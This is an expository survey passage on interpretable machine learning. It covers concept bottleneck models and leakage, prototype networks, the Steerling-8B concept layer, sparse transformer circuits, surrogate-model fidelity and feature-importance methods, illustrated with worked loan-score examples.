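Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays. An ordinary network goes straight from the image to the grade. Theirs first turned the image into scores for ten signs that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and then computed the grade from those scores alone:

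input → concepts → label

The layer that holds the scores is the concept bottleneck. To train it, someone has to label every image twice, once with its concepts and once with its grade. The concept loss penalises scores that differ from the concept labels, and the prediction loss penalises wrong grades. One way to train the network is to minimise both together:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × concept loss

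If λ is zero, the ten units need not correspond to their names, and the bottleneck is just a narrow layer. A larger λ keeps the scores closer to the radiologists' labels. Koh and colleagues also trained the two halves separately, so the second half learned to predict the grade from the radiologists' own labels.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it did on photographs of 200 bird species, for which the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The best bottleneck network identified about 80% of the birds, compared with about 83% for a comparable ordinary network. Gao and colleagues give the usual explanation for such losses, that the list of concepts leaves out some information the task needs.

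In return, people can correct the network while it is in use. If a radiologist sees a low score for bone spurs on an X-ray that plainly shows them, she can overwrite the score, and the second half of the network then recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the network's scores with the recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

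### When a score carries more than its name

This kind of correction relies on each score containing only information about the concept it is named after. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that scores can contain more. They used pictures of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". A second model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores, on pictures that contained no fours or fives. The correct answer for both concepts was "no" for every picture, so those answers could not help the model tell whether a digit was odd. The second model still did better than chance.

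The extra information was in the exact values of the scores. A network might give one picture 0.02 for "is a four" and another 0.09, because the second digit has a stroke that looks a little like part of a four. A person reads both scores as "no", but a second model can learn that digits scoring 0.09 tend to be nines. Researchers call this leakage. Joint training encourages it because scores that improve the final prediction lower the loss.

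Leakage makes a unit's name misleading, even though the unit's reported contribution to the output is still exact. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a unit named "sports" that also encodes gender. Changing the unit has exactly the predicted effect, but an auditor who reads the name will conclude that gender played no part. Overwriting a leaky score with 0 or 1 can also make the prediction worse, because it removes the hidden information that the second half of the network had learned to use.

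One remedy is to round every score to yes or no, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that natural fixes do not fully work. Another is to train the second half of the network only on true concept labels, which contain nothing to leak. But then it is not trained on the imperfect scores it will get in use, when nobody supplies the labels.

Other designers add a side channel, a set of unnamed units that also feed into the prediction, to carry the leftover information. This makes the named units less likely to encode information beyond their concepts. But if the side channel also carries the concepts, overwriting a named score changes the prediction little. Gao and colleagues describe CB-LLM, a 2025 design for language models that counters this with adversarial training. One part of the system is trained to recover the concepts from the side channel, while the side channel is trained to prevent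 that recovery.

Guide Labs used a compromise in its 2026 language model, Steerling-8B. During the first and longest phase of training, it replaced the model's own concept scores with the true labels, always at first and later about half the time. It also penalised overlap between the named and unnamed units. In a trial on a smaller model, the fit between concepts and their names scored about 3.7 on a five-point scale when the true labels were kept half the time, and about 2.6 when they were phased out early. Both versions predicted text equally well, so ordinary accuracy tests would not have revealed the poorer fit.

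### This looks like that

Prototype networks don't need concept labels. They explain how they classify a picture by showing which parts resemble parts of training pictures, much as a birdwatcher might say that a bird's head looks like a clay-coloured sparrow's. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*.

An ordinary image network first divides the picture into a grid, typically 7 by 7, and describes each cell with a list of numbers. ProtoPNet also stores about ten prototypes for each species, and each prototype is a list of the same length. For every cell and every prototype, the network computes d², the squared distance between the two lists, and converts it into a similarity:

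similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a close match with d² = 0.1 has a similarity of 2.4, and a poor one with d² = 4 has a similarity of 0.2. The network keeps only the best match for each prototype across the 49 cells. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these best matches. If a species had just two prototypes, each with a weight of 1, a close match to its head prototype and a poor match to its wing prototype would give it a score of 2.6.

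During training, the program repeatedly replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training picture of the same species. People can then see the prototype as a patch of a photograph instead of a list of numbers. On birds, ProtoPNet's accuracy came within a few percentage points of that of the ordinary networks it was built on.

The sum is as easy to follow as a point score, but the similarity scores in it may not match what people see as similar. The network isn't trained on people's judgements of which patches look alike, and it measures distance between its own lists of numbers. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added noise too faint for a person to see, and the prototype of a bird's head then matched another bird's belly. They also found that compressing a picture as an ordinary JPEG, which hardly changes its appearance, could change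 the similarities a good deal.

The noise was designed to fool the network, but JPEG compression is routine, and the network's similarity ratings can differ from people's even on ordinary pictures. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) found such a gap in their study *HIVE*, in which people rated how well patches matched their prototypes. The highlighted patch can also mislead because each grid cell in the later layers of an image network draws on a much wider area than the patch shown, so the match may depend on something outside it.

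Even when people agree that two patches match, they can't tell from the picture whether the network matched colour, shape or texture. Nauta and colleagues proposed measuring this by altering one property at a time and recording how much the similarity falls, which treats a supposedly readable network as a black box.

Researchers have since applied prototypes to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes PRISM, a 2026 design that builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each corresponding to a group of similar training examples. A reader can therefore see examples that resemble the text being generated, but still has to work out what they have in common.

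### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Earlier concept bottlenecks for text used short lists of concepts for narrow tasks, such as sorting news into sport, business and world affairs, but a general language model has to deal with any subject. In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and in June it published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

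The company had to make its own list of concepts. A language model from the French company Mistral tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. A program grouped these into 80,000 clusters. The Mistral model scored each cluster for coherence, and about 17,000 failed. It named the rest, and several rounds of merging near-duplicates left 33,732 concepts. Most are topics, but some describe tone or refer to demographic groups. A smaller model then used the list to label the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

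These labels indicate that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where. Steerling-8B gives every concept a strength between 0 and 1 at each token, and training compares the label with the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If the strengths at three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, that probability is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 1) = 0.6. The model can match the label by detecting the concept at any one token.

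Guide Labs had people assess the names for a sample of 100 concepts. Nine raters tried to name each concept after seeing only a list of words that occur unusually often in passages with that label. In 55% of responses they found a recognisable idea, and in 17% they judged the words incoherent or noisy. Eight raters then scored possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The machine-generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other raters averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from related concepts averaged 2.72 or less. The machine-generated names therefore describe the labelled passages about as well as names written by people. The study did not test whether the corresponding unit in Steerling-8B responds to the same idea.

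The company used the Mistral model again for that, showing it the words that each concept most promotes in Steerling-8B's output and asking how well they fit the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. This was not an independent check, because the same model had tagged the text and named the concepts. Guide Labs also devised the other interpretability measures it reports and ran the tests itself.

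### How one output score breaks down

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. In most models the score comes from a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that has no readable parts. Steerling-8B has a concept layer just before this last step, which splits the hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

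The discovered concepts are 101,196 additional units that the model learned without labels. The residual is what the other two parts don't capture. Each concept has a direction, which is a fixed list of 4,096 numbers, and contributes that direction multiplied by the concept's current strength. The last step is linear, so a token's score is the sum of the parts' contributions.

Suppose the model is scoring the word "bank". The figures are invented, and the remainder combines the two unlabelled parts.

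| Part | Strength × match with "bank" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Personal finance (named) | 0.8 × 1.5 | +1.2 |
| Team sports (named) | 0.5 × −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Unlabelled remainder | | +0.9 |
| Total score | | 1.7 |

The three parts add up exactly to the score, whereas a surrogate fitted after training would only approximate it. But they would do so even if the concepts were useless, because Guide Labs defines the residual as the hidden state minus the other two parts. The explanation's usefulness therefore depends on how much of the score the named concepts account for.

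Here they add up to 0.8, less than the remainder of 0.9. If "shop" scored 1.5, the model would choose "bank", but it would have chosen "shop" without the unlabelled remainder. A reader who saw that personal finance favoured "bank" might take that as the reason for the choice. The remainder could come from grammar or spelling, or from something the reader would want to know about, such as the sex of the person in the text.

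Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports finding thousands of recognisable ideas among the discovered concepts, including British spelling, typing errors, broken characters and the word "you" across six languages. These names came after training, so they have the same weakness as other after-the-fact explanations, because nothing in training tied the units to them.

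Guide Labs measures how much of each score the concept layer accounts for by comparing the sizes of the three parts:

share = (|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |residual|)

The average is 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% for the version that follows instructions. The release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gave an earlier figure of "over 84%". All three figures count named and discovered concepts together, so they don't measure how much passes through named concepts alone. If the remainder in the example were 0.7 from discovered concepts and 0.2 from the residual, the share would be 1.5/1.7, or 88%, almost the same as the real average. The named concepts would account for only 47%, and they could account for far less without changing the published figure.

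*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version of the concept layer that had no residual, so every prediction had to go through named or discovered concepts. But in a later trial, a smaller model trained without a residual scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, against 36% with one. Guide Labs kept the residual and switched it off at random during training so that the model could not depend on it too much. This seems to have had some effect, since Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished model makes little difference on several tests.

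The named and unnamed parts can also overlap, as in earlier designs with a side channel. Guide Labs' measure of overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second phase of training, but rose to 2.86 when it trained the model to follow instructions. The company isn't sure why. The more the parts overlap, the less a user can assume that suppressing a named concept removes the idea.

### Editing a concept and masking a word

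Steering, in which a user strengthens or weakens a concept while the model writes, is the equivalent of a radiologist's correction. Guide Labs tried this on 72 concepts near the end of the first phase of training. The Mistral model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the concept and one for how well it read. Adding a concept's direction to the hidden state scored 1.07 for the concept and 0.97 for quality. Asking for the concept in the prompt expressed it less clearly (0.91) but produced much better text (1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the company steered the model.

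Knowing exactly how concepts add up to a score was not enough to make the concepts work as controls. Guide Labs traced the problem to training, which had never included hidden states altered in this way. It added short phases of training with such changes, and after the second phase of training the scores were 1.25 and 1.06.

Unlike most language models, which write from left to right, Steerling-8B fills in blanks. During training, the program hides tokens behind a special mask, and the model learns to restore them. To write, the model starts with a block of 64 masks and fills in the position where it is most confident, then the next most confident, until the block is complete.

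The mask is useful for explanation because training has given it a meaning, "no information here". An analyst can measure how much a word in the prompt matters by comparing the score with the word in place and the score with the mask in its place. For most language models, a prompt with a masked word would be unlike their training data. Guide Labs masked parts of the user's questions when it trained the model to follow instructions, so that masked prompts would still resemble what the model was trained on.

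The company's own attribution method is less direct. It changes the input gradually from the mask to the word and adds up the effects along the way. The model was trained on both masks and words, but not on the numerical blends of the two that the method uses in between.

### What the concept layer costs

The best evidence on how a concept layer affects performance comes from an experiment in which Guide Labs changed only that layer. It trained four families of models, consisting of left-to-right and fill-in-the-blank models, each with and without the layer. For each of four computing budgets, it trained models of several sizes, adjusting the amount of text to fit the budget, and estimated the best result achievable with that budget.

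*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* concludes that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays fixed as scale increases. The paper describes its range of compute budgets as three orders of magnitude, but the listed budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to about 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50. Training Steerling-8B took roughly 250 times as many operations as the largest of these budgets.

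The results rule out a penalty that grew within that range. Ten times as much computing lowered the best error in predicting text (the loss) by about 13% for left-to-right models without the layer and 15% for those with it. For fill-in-the-blank models, the figures were about 11% and 15%. Guide Labs explains the faster improvement by saying that small models with the layer start at a disadvantage, which shrinks as they grow. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the layer takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest one but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This makes the lasting penalty hard to estimate, and there is no otherwise identical version of Steerling-8B without the layer to compare it with.

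The company's interpretability measures also improved with scale, though Steerling-8B fell slightly short of some forecasts. The company had predicted from the small models that the concept layer would account for 91.5% of each score, but it accounted for 87.6%.

Comparisons with other companies' models are looser. On seven benchmarks, the base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times more computing, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of about 58%. Steerling-8B is about six percentage points below that mean, or about 10% in relative terms. The gap is wider for the version trained to follow instructions, which scored 33.6% on a different set of tests, against a mean of about 45% for five peers. These peers date from 2023 to early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how Steerling-8B compares with the small models of late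 2026.

The concept layer may not cause all of the gap. Guide Labs found that it had trained the model on too little mathematics and code at first and had hidden too many words late in the first phase, which damaged the model's general knowledge. A second phase of training repaired much of this, raising the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from about 30% to 46%.

### Making the wiring simple

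The concept layer explains only the last step, from concepts to words. It doesn't explain how the billions of parameters beneath it classified a passage as being about personal finance. Guide Labs acknowledges this and doesn't claim that the whole model is understandable.

OpenAI has worked on those inner steps instead. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Leo Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. The transformer, the standard design for language models, normally connects each unit to many others, and each connection has a weight. After every training step, the team set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero. The units have no names, but each has so few connections that a person may be able to trace them.

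The team then chose simple tasks and, for each one, removed every unit the task did not need by fixing the unit's output at its average. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those found in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In this task's circuit, one unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. The circuit still works when the team disables the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task without the circuit.

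Another circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging over the preceding text. The team predicted from this that a long stretch of text would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. A successful prediction like this is stronger evidence for an explanation of a circuit than a plausible name for it, because the prediction could easily have failed.

Sparse models require much more extra computing than a concept layer does. The OpenAI team estimates that its sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of equal ability, both to train and to run. The team also struggled to keep circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, while Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters. People still have to work out what each unit does, one task at a time.

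## What can be learned by fitting a readable model to another model's predictions?

A lender that already uses an opaque model may not want to rebuild it with a concept layer or sparse weights. An analyst can instead record the model's outputs for some inputs, such as past loan applications, and fit a surrogate (a tree, a rule set or a GAM) to those outputs. The analyst then compares the two models on inputs not used in the fitting, in case the surrogate has only memorised the recorded outputs.

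For decisions, fidelity is usually the share of these held-out inputs on which the two models agree. For scores, it is usually a typical gap between the two models' scores. A surrogate can do well on one measure and worse on the other. For example, the best additive fit to the loan score matches every decision but is slightly off on every score.

A surrogate can be trained on as many examples as the computing budget allows, which is an advantage over models trained on real outcomes. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, but the opaque model can score an invented borrower immediately.

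### Inventing inputs to query

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) used this advantage to fix a weakness of ordinary decision trees. Each split divides the training cases into smaller groups, so the splits near the bottom of the tree are based on very few cases. Their method, TREPAN, adds invented cases until there are at least 1,000 at each split, and uses the neural network to classify them.

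TREPAN invents a case by drawing a value for each feature separately, according to how common each value is in the training data. The case must also satisfy the splits above it in the tree. On the branch for applicants with jobs, for example, every invented applicant has a job, but TREPAN draws the level of debt at random.

TREPAN grows the tree where it expects the largest gain in fidelity, which it estimates for each leaf as

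reach × (1 − fidelity)

Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A leaf that receives 10% and agrees on 50% of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

A split can also combine several conditions, as "at least m of these n". The split "at least two of: steady job, low debt" reproduces every decision in the loan example by itself. TREPAN stops expanding a leaf when further queries make it very likely that the network gives nearly all inputs there the same answer. In the experiments, it also stopped once a tree had 15 splits.

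Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four datasets. On records of 303 heart patients, the network classified 84.5% of new cases correctly and TREPAN's tree 81.8%. C4.5, a standard program that learned a tree directly from the records, reached 71.0%. TREPAN's trees were also more accurate than C4.5's on the other three datasets, though by smaller margins. For recognising protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 10 splits and C4.5's had 155.

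Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. At the lower figure, the tree and the network disagree on about one case in seven, and in those cases the tree would explain a prediction that the network did not make.

### Compiling a forest into one tree

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, wrote a program that takes an ensemble of trees, such as a random forest, and finds the smallest single tree that gives the same answer for every possible input.

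A single decision tree can match a forest exactly because a forest only compares features with fixed thresholds. Suppose the forest's trees compare an applicant's income with two thresholds and debt with one. These thresholds divide income into three ranges and debt into two, making six boxes. The forest's vote is the same everywhere inside a box, so a single tree that gives the forest's prediction for each box matches the forest for every applicant.

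To find the shallowest such tree, the program considers blocks of neighbouring boxes. If the forest's vote is the same throughout a block, one leaf is enough and the depth is 0. Otherwise the tree has to cut the block in two, and the depth it needs is

1 + the depth needed by the harder of the two parts

for whichever cut makes this smallest. Like GOSDT, the program stores its results so that it never has to solve the same block twice. It also uses the fact that part of a block never needs a deeper tree than the whole block, which lets it skip many of the possible cuts.

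The main obstacle is the number of blocks. A feature with h thresholds has (h + 1)(h + 2)/2 possible ranges, and these numbers multiply across features, so three thresholds on each of ten features give ten billion blocks. The problem is NP-hard, and so is checking that a given tree matches a forest everywhere.

Vidal and colleagues tried the program on small forests of ten trees, each at most three splits deep, using datasets with 7 to 17 features. These are the average results when the program looked for the shallowest tree:

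| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the equivalent tree | Leaves after pruning | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsar signals | 43 | 20 | 13 | 0.01 |
| FICO credit data | 47 | 71 | 16 | 0.05 |
| COMPAS | 47 | 120 | 31 | 0.01 |
| Wheat seeds | 56 | 451 | 22 | 0.37 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 | 0.91 |
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 | 39 |

When the goal was the fewest leaves instead, the breast cancer tree shrank to 890 leaves, but the search took 23 minutes. In tests on parts of the FICO data, the time grew exponentially with the number of features but much more slowly with the number of trees.

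A faster version still matches the original model's predictions exactly but doesn't guarantee the smallest tree. It took 0.28 seconds on average, produced trees about 20% larger, and handled a dataset with 50 features and over 130,000 rows in under a minute. It uses general-purpose optimisation software to prove that a block has only one answer. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, that software has become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware.

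A tree with 2,279 leaves is too large to read, even if it matches the forest exactly. Much of its size comes from reproducing the forest's predictions for inputs that may never occur, such as a pregnant man. The pruned trees in the table leave out every split that has no training cases on one side. They were about as accurate as the forests on new cases, but they are no longer guaranteed to match the forest on every input.

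Exact compilation also preserves the forest's complexity, even where it doesn't improve accuracy. On the COMPAS records, the tree with the fewest leaves had 37 on average and, like the forest, was right about 66% of the time. The three-rule list that CORELS learned from the outcomes of the same 6,907 people was about as accurate.

### Why matching predictions is not enough

An exactly equivalent tree responds to every change in the input as the forest does, so it shows which features the forest's answers depend on. A surrogate that matches the model only on the available data may not show this. Suppose that in the lender's records everybody with a steady job (A) also has low debt (B), and everybody without one has high debt. Three simple surrogates have perfect fidelity to the loan score 2A + B + 3AB on these records.

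| Steady job | Low debt | In the records? | Loan score | 6A | 6B | 3A + 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

In one surrogate only the job matters, in another only debt matters, and in the third they matter equally. None of the three describes the model correctly. Testing them on held-out records would not reveal the mistake, because job and debt are linked in the same way in those records. For an applicant with a job and high debt, the surrogates predict 6, 0 and 3, while the model gives 2. The surrogate 6A therefore predicts approval for an applicant whom the lender refuses.

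TREPAN could avoid this mistake because it draws each feature separately. After splitting on the job, it would generate applicants with a job and high debt, find that the model refuses them, and add a split on debt. But these applicants are off-distribution. This is harmless when the model is a fixed formula like the loan score, but if it is a trained network, the surrogate could use its few splits to match predictions that mean little.

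Rules learned without access to a model can also have high fidelity to it. Mahya and Fürnkranz (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Interpretable Models to Post-Hoc Explanations*, trained random forests on four datasets and explained them with GLocalX, which merges explanations of single predictions into one set of rules. They also ran JRip, a rule learner trained only on the real outcomes. JRip's rules agreed with the forest more often than GLocalX's on all four datasets. When the task was to predict from census data who earns more than $50,000 a year, JRip's rules agreed with the forest 95.7% of the time, compared with 94.2% for GLocalX's.

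The comparison favoured JRip somewhat, since it learned from 80% of each dataset and GLocalX from 20%. Even so, JRip's rules matched the forest strikingly well for a model trained without using it, probably because two reasonably accurate models of the same outcomes will agree on most cases. A fidelity of 94% is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate has captured anything particular to the model it imitates. Analysts can learn more by checking how far the surrogate's fidelity exceeds that of a similar model trained on outcomes.

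The two sets of rules also used different conditions. One of GLocalX's rules predicted a high income for people aged 41 to 49 who worked at least 57 hours a week, while one of JRip's predicted a high income for married people with capital gains of at least $5,178.

### Twelve ways to summarise a random forest

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest comparison of these methods so far. It compares 12 methods for summarising forests of 500 trees. Most fit a readable model to the forest's predictions, but some pick out or combine parts of its trees. The team also trained an ordinary decision tree on the real outcomes for reference.

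They used 11 simulations and 67 real datasets, of which 28 were for regression (predicting a number) and 39 for classification (predicting a category). For each summary, they measured how far its predictions were from the forest's, how closely its use of features matched the forest's, how many parts it had, how well it predicted real outcomes and how long it took to build. In the simulations, where they knew which features affected the outcome, they also checked whether each summary used those features and left out the ones that were only noise.

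For regression, surrogate locally interpretable models came closest to the forest's predictions on 23 of the 28 datasets. This method uses a short tree with a separate formula in each leaf. (It is abbreviated SLIM but is unrelated to the point-score method of that name.) A single linear formula was among the best three methods on 14 of the 28 datasets, and the team recommends it where it does about as well, because one formula is easier to read than several.

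For classification, a method called inTrees had the best average rank. It collects rules from the branches of the forest's trees and arranges those that best predict the real outcomes in a short list. So the closest match again came from a method that was not fitted to the forest's predictions.

The "most representative tree", the one of the forest's 500 trees that most resembles the rest, matched the forest's use of features better than either method. In two of the regression simulations, it was both the best at matching the forest's use of features and the worst at matching its predictions. This is not surprising, because a single tree can use the same features as the forest, but its predictions are not averaged over 500 trees.

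The opposite happened in a simulation with 20 yes-or-no features, where the outcome depended only on whether exactly one of two particular features was "yes". RuleFit, which combines rules with a weighted sum, came closest to the forest's predictions but used quite different features.

A likely reason is that each split in a forest's trees can use only a feature from a small random selection, about four out of 20 in this case. In roughly six splits out of ten, neither of the two useful features is in the selection, so the tree has to split on noise if it splits at all. A summary that uses only the two useful features therefore describes the forest less accurately than one that includes noise features, though it may describe the data better. The most representative tree included most of the noise features, as a tree from such a forest would.

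Even Mairhöfer and colleagues' measure of feature use only partly tests faithfulness, because it records which features a summary uses but not whether they affect the prediction in the same way as they do in the original model. The surrogate 3A + 3B uses exactly the same features as the loan score but is still wrong about applicants who have only one of them.

The rankings also depend on the software. The classification tests excluded six of the 12 methods, including SLIM, because the available programs only handled regression. One method produced results for only 13 of the 28 regression datasets. The team mostly used default or recommended settings and kept the trees small by requiring each leaf to hold at least a tenth of the training cases, so tuning could change the order. They counted SLIM's splits but not the numbers in its leaf formulas, which makes it look simpler than it is.

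### Auditing a score that nobody can query

Outsiders often cannot send invented cases to a secret model, but they may be able to obtain records of the scores it gave and what happened afterwards. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) proposed fitting two GAMs to such records, one to predict the secret model's score and the other to predict the real outcome. Both use the same people and features, so an auditor can subtract one set of curves from the other.

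Suppose that, on a common scale, a steady job adds 3.5 points in the model of a lender's secret score and 2 points in the model of actual repayments. The score then appears to give a job more weight than the repayment records justify. To make the scales match, the researchers first stretch or compress parts of the secret score so that it rises in step with the real risk. They also calculate confidence intervals to check whether the differences could be noise.

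They checked the method on scores whose contents were known. For the stop-and-frisk score of Goel and colleagues, the readable model recovered the 3, 1 and 1 points and gave zero to everything else. They also tested a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The released data had 16 features, and the police said the score used eight of them. The readable model had nearly flat curves for the other eight, including race and sex.

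Tan and colleagues then applied the method to COMPAS, using the records ProPublica had obtained. The two models agreed closely on how the number of prior offences affects risk, but disagreed on race and sex. Judged by the outcomes, the scores seemed too high for black defendants and for women, and too low for white defendants and for men. But past discrimination may have affected who was charged, so the outcomes are not a neutral standard.

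The readable model reproduced COMPAS scores poorly. Its predictions were typically off by about 2 points on a ten-point scale, and a random forest did no better. Adding 3,000 more people to the training data barely helped, so a lack of records was probably not the main problem.

The researchers suspected that COMPAS used information missing from the data, so they compared the errors of the two readable models. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the models should tend to make their largest errors on the same people. The correlation between the errors was about 0.1 for COMPAS, which was small but clearly above zero, and close to zero for the other scores. This test would miss a feature that affects the score but not the outcome.

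The missing information weakens the finding about race. If COMPAS uses a factor that is correlated with race but absent from the records, that factor's effect may appear in the readable model as an effect of race. Rudin saw the same weakness in ProPublica's linear model. The comparison can show that scores differ by race among people whose recorded features are otherwise similar, but not that race is an input to the formula.

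The method has also revealed a difference that no one was looking for. In records from Lending Club, an online lender, having a mortgage was linked to a higher risk of default in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the US housing crisis, than in later years. This pattern was much weaker in the lender's scores than in the actual defaults. Tan and colleagues suggest that the lender may have updated its scores slowly, though they could not check this.

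### Borrowing interactions from a foundation model

A readable model can also use what an opaque one has learned without imitating its predictions. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) normally find pairs of interacting features with FAST, a fast, greedy procedure that doesn't look for groups of three or more. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, April 2026) presents TabDistill, which instead gets its list of interactions from a tabular foundation model. This is a large neural network, trained in advance on many tables, that can make predictions for a new table without further training.

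TabDistill gives the table to one of these networks, TabPFN-2. For each row, an algorithm called SPEX then hides different combinations of features to identify groups that jointly affect the prediction. TabDistill counts how often each group appears across rows and passes the most frequent ones to the EBM. The EBM learns the shape of each interaction from the real outcomes, so it is not a surrogate meant to explain TabPFN-2 and doesn't need to match its predictions. If SPEX identifies the wrong group, the EBM gets a less useful term.

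Jia and colleagues tested TabDistill on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, all with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. They ranked it against FAST, RuleFit and six variants of TabDistill. These are average ranks, where lower is better:

| Measure | Interactions allowed | TabDistill | FAST | RuleFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (regression) | 1 | 1.82 | 3.56 | 6.71 |
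| Average error (regression) | 8 | 4.23 | 4.91 | 4.71 |
| AUC (classification) | 1 | 2.80 | 4.05 | 4.91 |
| AUC (classification) | 6 | 4.00 | 3.66 | 4.16 |

TabDistill's lead was clearest when the EBM could include only one interaction, which is also when the model is easiest to read. The choice of method mattered less when more interactions were allowed, and FAST had a slightly higher AUC with five and six.

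Ranks do not show how large the improvements are. In the one case that Jia and colleagues describe in detail, predicting the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500s, the average error was $536 with TabDistill's interactions and $540 with FAST's, a difference of less than 1%. In a separate comparison on regression datasets, the EBM with TabDistill's interactions did better than XGBoost but was less accurate than TabPFN.

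TabDistill can pass on the foundation model's mistakes, including interactions that are not real, and querying the network so many times takes a lot of computation on large tables. Its larger groups of features are also harder to read. In the Fiat data, one group combined longitude, latitude and whether the car was a sport model. Sport models were cheapest in the north-east, where the other cars were most expensive. FAST could not have found this pattern as a single term.

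## What does changing one input reveal?

An analyst who only wants to know how much one feature matters can skip the surrogate and probe the original model directly.

### Removing one part

Occlusion removes one part of an input and records how far the output falls:

effect of feature j = f(x) − f(x with j removed)

With a photograph, the analyst usually covers one patch with a plain square, moves the square across the picture, and maps how much the model's score drops at each position. In a comparison in *DECAF* (You, 2026), this took 49 model runs per image.

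A loan model computes an applicant's score as 2A + B + 3AB, where A = 1 means a steady job and B = 1 means low debt. An applicant with both scores 6. Setting A to 0 lowers the score by 5, to 1, and setting B to 0 lowers it by 4, to 2. The drops add up to 9, more than the whole score, because each includes the 3 points from the interaction between A and B. Each drop correctly measures the effect of its own change, but the drops are not shares of the score. Shapley values do divide the score into shares, by averaging each feature's contribution over all orders of adding the features.

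Occlusion can also understate a feature's importance. If a lender approves anyone who has either a job or a guarantor, removing one from an applicant who has both doesn't change the decision. Occlusion therefore gives each feature an effect of zero, even though the lender would refuse the applicant if both were removed.

### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, measures how much a model relies on a feature across a whole table. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each row gets a value from some other row, and records how much the average error (the loss) rises:

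importance of j = average loss with column j shuffled − average loss with column j intact

Suppose half of a lender's past applicants had both features and repaid, while the other half had neither and defaulted. The loan score separates the two groups perfectly. After the analyst shuffles the job column, about half of the good borrowers appear to have no job and the lender would refuse them, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Shuffling the debt column also lowers accuracy to 75%, so the two features matter equally by this measure. If the analyst instead averages the squared change in the score, the average is 7.25 for the job and 4.25 for debt, so the measured importance also depends on the choice of loss.

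### Setting a feature to every value

Neither method shows the shape of an effect, such as whether risk rises steadily with age or jumps at 60. For that, analysts often plot partial dependence. They set the feature to one value v for everybody, average the predictions, and repeat for other values:

PD(v) = (1/N) × the sum of f(xᵢ with feature j set to v) over all N people

If everyone in the lender's records had a job, half would score 6 and half would score 2, an average of 4. If no one had a job, half would score 1 and half would score 0, an average of 0.5. The effect of having a job, as measured by partial dependence, is therefore 3.5 points.

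Individual conditional expectation plots show one line per person. For an applicant with low debt, the line rises from 1 to 6 as the job input changes from 0 to 1. For an applicant with high debt, it rises only from 0 to 2. The partial dependence plot shows the average of these lines, which hides the interaction between job and debt.

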